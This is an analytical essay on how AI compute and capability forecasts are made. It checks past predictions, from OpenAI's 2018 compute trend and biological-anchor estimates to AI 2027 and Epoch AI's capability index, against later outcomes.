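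Whether the three delays are getting shorter depends on where we start counting. Crafts gives 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, counting electricity from the first commercial power stations. The acceleration after 1995 came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. But Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894 and the computer era in 1971, which makes both delays about 25 years. Counting steam from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead of Watt's adds more than half a century to its delay.

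AI has no agreed starting date either. Counting 25 years from AlexNet in 2012 gives 2037, while counting 40 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2062.

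## Compute forecasts: how they are made and how past ones turned out

Several forecasts of AI's computing power are now old enough to check against what happened. In most of them, the forecaster first projects how much compute developers will have, then estimates what AI systems will be able to do with it. Either step can be wrong when the other is right, and forecasters have been more accurate on the first, at least over a year or two.

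### Extending a cost trend

The simplest projection assumes that computing costs will keep falling at their past rate. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used data on 53 technologies to work out how wrong such forecasts usually are. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and later costs start from wherever the last shock left them. If each year's shock is unrelated to the next, the typical error is:

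error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term covers future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster estimates the trend from limited data, and a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up each year.

Suppose a typical shock moves costs by about 20%. The forecast would then typically be wrong by these factors:

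| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Farmer and Lafond found that real shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, which makes forecast errors larger. Epoch AI's trend for the performance per dollar of AI chips starts in 2023, so forecasts based on it are closer to the middle column.

The measure can also be misleading. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that figures such as peak FLOP per second describe theoretical limits and become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. Cost trends also leave out increases in spending, which accounted for most of the growth in training compute.

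### Checking the trend against supplies

A supply-side forecast starts with the physical inputs. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. That would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Assumed supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
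|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first limit. But the lower estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of that figure, so the conclusion depends on supplies exceeding those estimates.

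To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

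On the supply side, Epoch AI assumed that US data center capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60. That leaves 30 gigawatts for AI. If the largest company has a third of this and devotes 80% of its share to one training run, it can use about 8 gigawatts, enough for the run. The estimate is sensitive to its inputs because it subtracts one large number from another. If total capacity reached only 80 gigawatts, AI would have a third less.

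*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reaches a similar scale by projecting the growth of individual systems. If that growth continues, the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

Epoch AI's study estimates what would be possible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it, and leaves aside whether they will. Its limit for 2030 is also a poor guide to delays before then. Shortages of chip packaging, memory and buildings with power held companies back in 2024 and 2025, when the largest training runs were hundreds of times smaller than that limit.

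### When one training run needs too many chips

Training compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so each record run needs a larger share of that supply:

share after t years = starting share × (growth in training compute ÷ growth in chip capacity)^t

By Epoch AI's figures, training compute grows 5-fold a year and the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold, so training compute as a share of that new computing power doubles every year. A starting share of 2%, chosen only for illustration, would pass 30% after about 3.9 years. A company could hardly go much higher, because its competitors also need chips and it needs computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI's best guess in its 2024 study was that one run could use 26% of the power capacity of AI data centers.

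(The 2.5-fold figure describes sales, while a training run uses chips that companies already own. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at nearly the same rate, because most chips in it will be recent.)

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, does give a starting share. It estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. The time until one run needs 30% depends heavily on the growth rates:

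| Starting share | Growth in training compute | Growth in chip capacity | Years until 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (illustrative) | 5× | 2.5× | 3.9 |
| 2.5% | 5× | 2.3× | 3.2 |
| 2.5% | 4× | 2.3× | 4.5 |
| 2% (illustrative) | 5× | 3.4× | 7.0 |

Training compute could still grow after that, but only as fast as chip capacity. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years at 5-fold annual growth and 5 years at 2.5-fold.

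The capacity of a single site is a tighter limit. The largest site, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could do about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have reached about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026 and would occupy nearly the whole site for those three months. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site grows only 3.3-fold a year, so a developer staying on the fivefold trend would soon have to train for longer or use several sites.

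### Converting compute into capability

Forecasters often predict AI capability from compute by extending past results. The main reason to expect this method to work is that larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. *AI in 2030* uses the method to predict benchmark scores, but only for tasks on which models have already started to improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because existing benchmarks may leave out the hardest parts of human work.

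Other forecasters have compared computer hardware with the human brain. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. His estimate comes to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, and he expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 gaming card from 2020, has about that peak speed. Moravec was right about the hardware, but no program that ran on such a card in 2020 came close to matching a person across the full range of mental tasks.

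In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used several yardsticks for the computation this training would take. One was the computation a human brain does in about 30 years (10⁹ seconds), which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra gave this figure little weight because evolution had already prepared the brain to learn. At the other extreme was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She placed most of her probability on estimates between the two, for neural networks that do roughly as much calculation as a brain and need a great deal of training data.

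Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Her biological estimates of the training compute needed do little to narrow the range of dates, because they run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training compute growing fivefold a year would take 24 years to cover that gap, even if growth never slowed.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for simulating a brain. Eighteen years of simulation would take:

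10¹⁸ × 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds = 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 4's training run came close to that in 2025. Carey had said that this much compute might produce the intelligence of an adult if the AI's learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's. Models of that time had more factual knowledge than any 18-year-old, but *AI in 2030* notes that they still failed to apply reasoning steps that would seem natural to a person. Carey's condition probably did not hold, so this outcome doesn't refute the claim, but reaching the milestone was a poor signal of human-level ability.

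*On AI and Compute*, a reply to Carey, argues for lower estimates of the brain's computing power, including Moravec's. If those estimates are right, developers had enough compute to simulate a childhood by 2018, so they must have lacked something else.

### How well did people forecast compute?

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It did not claim to know how long the trend would last, but thought it could continue for several more years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five more.

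Growth fell below this trend almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's chart, used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. Tenfold annual growth would have produced a run several hundred times larger by mid-2020, but GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2024 Hot Chips conference, ServeTheHome reports, OpenAI lowered its estimate of growth to six- or sevenfold a year before 2018 and fourfold afterwards. Over five years, tenfold growth multiplies compute by 100,000 and fourfold growth by about 1,000, so extending the original trend gave an estimate about 100 times too high.

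Carey had argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and the most a technology company could spend on one experiment at $20 billion. Compute was growing about 10.8-fold a year and its price was falling by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year, so costs were growing six- to ninefold a year. At that rate, they would reach $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.2 years. Carey's published range is 3.7 to 4.6 years because one of his formulas confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. He thought the trend might last ten years with government money and a hardware breakthrough.

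Carey was right that the trend could not last, and he was more accurate than Brockman, but cost did not end the trend. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost roughly $100 million, far below Carey's limit. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that the trend ended because developers had already made the easiest improvements by 2018.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute* (2022), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They extended OpenAI's trend at constant prices and found that by about 2026 a single training run would cost more than the annual output of the US economy. They expected a slowdown because of cost, limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips. OpenAI's trend had already been over for four years when the paper was published. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three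 years, so anyone who took their warning to mean that scaling was nearly finished would have been badly wrong.

Forecasts over a shorter period have done better. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated future chip supplies for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that appeared in April 2025. We can compare his figures with later estimates:

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
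|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 15 to 20 million |
| Leading company's compute, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Power for AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

The lower world total and the power estimate come from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 1.7 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

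Dean was close on the total and on the leading company's share, though he was forecasting only nine months ahead and knew what chips manufacturers planned to make. His forecast for the largest training run was about eight times too high. He had assumed that the leading company would devote 40% of its compute to training a single model. A larger run may have taken place without outsiders knowing, but OpenAI, at least, seems to have divided its compute differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

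A 2021 forecast of chip components by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac has a mixed record, which Veedrac reviewed in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. Veedrac was right that funding could grow enormously, and AI chips improved faster than expected. DRAM, which Veedrac had expected to stop improving, continued to double in density about once a decade. But the density of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, hardly improved between TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer generations, and an industry roadmap postponed one target for shrinking circuits from 2028 to 2033. Chips got faster anyway because designers found other ways to raise performance, so someone who had predicted transistor density exactly could still have been wrong about the speed of AI chips.

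### How well did they forecast capability and direction?

AI 2027 also made dated predictions about what AI would be able to do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the figure to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule.

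The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as the group's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

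Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to one survey predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of one year's overestimates. That seems reasonable for a handful of benchmarks.

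AI 2027 was broadly right that coding agents would become useful sooner than agents for personal errands such as ordering food. But this forecast relied on watching early products and companies' plans, and a chart of chip performance would not have shown which kind of agent would succeed first. In his analysis of hardware, Dean correctly expected packaging and memory to limit chip production, but he thought processor wafers were very unlikely to do so within three years. About a year later, TSMC could not meet demand for its 3-nanometer wafers.

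Veedrac admits to overestimating new kinds of memory, most of which failed. Companies mainly stacked more of the existing kinds. Lohn and Musser expected a shift toward more efficient algorithms. Algorithms did improve quickly, but developers increased compute at the same time.

A 2026 scorecard found a similar record for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. The scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong. The others are still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would become less important. Their importance depends at least as much on companies' decisions about releasing models as on hardware.

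### Did compute growth predict the effect of reasoning models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broad measure of ability that we can compare with compute. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the highest score among models without reasoning has risen by 6 points a year.

Training compute growing fivefold a year rises by 0.7 powers of ten. If the index depended only on that compute, we could work out the gain from each tenfold increase:

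6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 9 points

14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points

The same growth in compute therefore came with more than twice as much progress once models could reason. A forecaster who predicted compute perfectly but used the rate for non-reasoning models would have underestimated the two-year gain by 16 points.

Growth in chip sales does not predict the change either. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year from 2024, so its growth was slowing when the index sped up. The 2023 surge may have contributed to the speedup after a delay, by giving companies enough chips to experiment with reinforcement learning and to let models write long answers. But there has been only one such surge, so this is hard to distinguish from coincidence.

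Epoch AI makes a reasonable case that scale still mattered. Many researchers had expected models to need better ways of using compute while answering, and the breakthrough came once models were good enough for reinforcement learning to work. More compute for reinforcement learning then improved them further. DeepSeek applied the method to a smaller model and did not get the same results, which supports this account. But Epoch AI also concedes that breakthroughs in methods are inherently hard to predict, and believing that such a breakthrough would be needed is much weaker than forecasting when it would come or how much it would help. Hardware trends may have shown that reasoning models were becoming possible, but they did not predict the faster rise.

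The index is also an imperfect measure. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian model, which treats each model's score as a range of possible values with different probabilities. It did so to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and to let people compare models directly. The uncertainty matters most when scores are close. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, gaps that amount to only a couple of months of progress at the recent rate. Measuring a trend across the change requires scores that Epoch AI calculated with the same method throughout, because otherwise a revision could look like progress.

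### Why forecasters still disagree

*AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, investment, data and power will keep growing exponentially until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. It says a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or power could slow this growth, while AI that automates research could speed it up. The forecast leaves little room for error because, at its own growth rates, one training run's share of the world's AI chips would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 30% sometime between late 2028 and early 2030.

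The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In a series of essays, he argues that reinforcement learning gets little information from each unit of compute, and that much of the recent improvement comes from letting models write for longer, which raises the cost of every answer. If he is right, developers could keep adding compute on schedule and still see smaller gains. The ECI had shown no slowdown by November 2026, but one that begins in 2027 would not be visible yet.

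The AI Futures Project expects the most dramatic change, although it also thinks that growth in training compute will slow. In early 2026, it calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace and compute and research staff grew more slowly, the period in which AI goes from fully automating coding to far exceeding human abilities would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Two of its forecasters expected full automation of coding to come later, with median dates of 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Eli Lifland. Their forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, so evidence about research productivity should change them more than evidence about chips.

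Better compute forecasts would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement about AI progress. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty is about what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Epoch AI notes that people also disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI. Two people who expect the same scores in 2028 can still expect human-level AI decades apart if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what makes workers useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on its index, met the standard it sets for employees.
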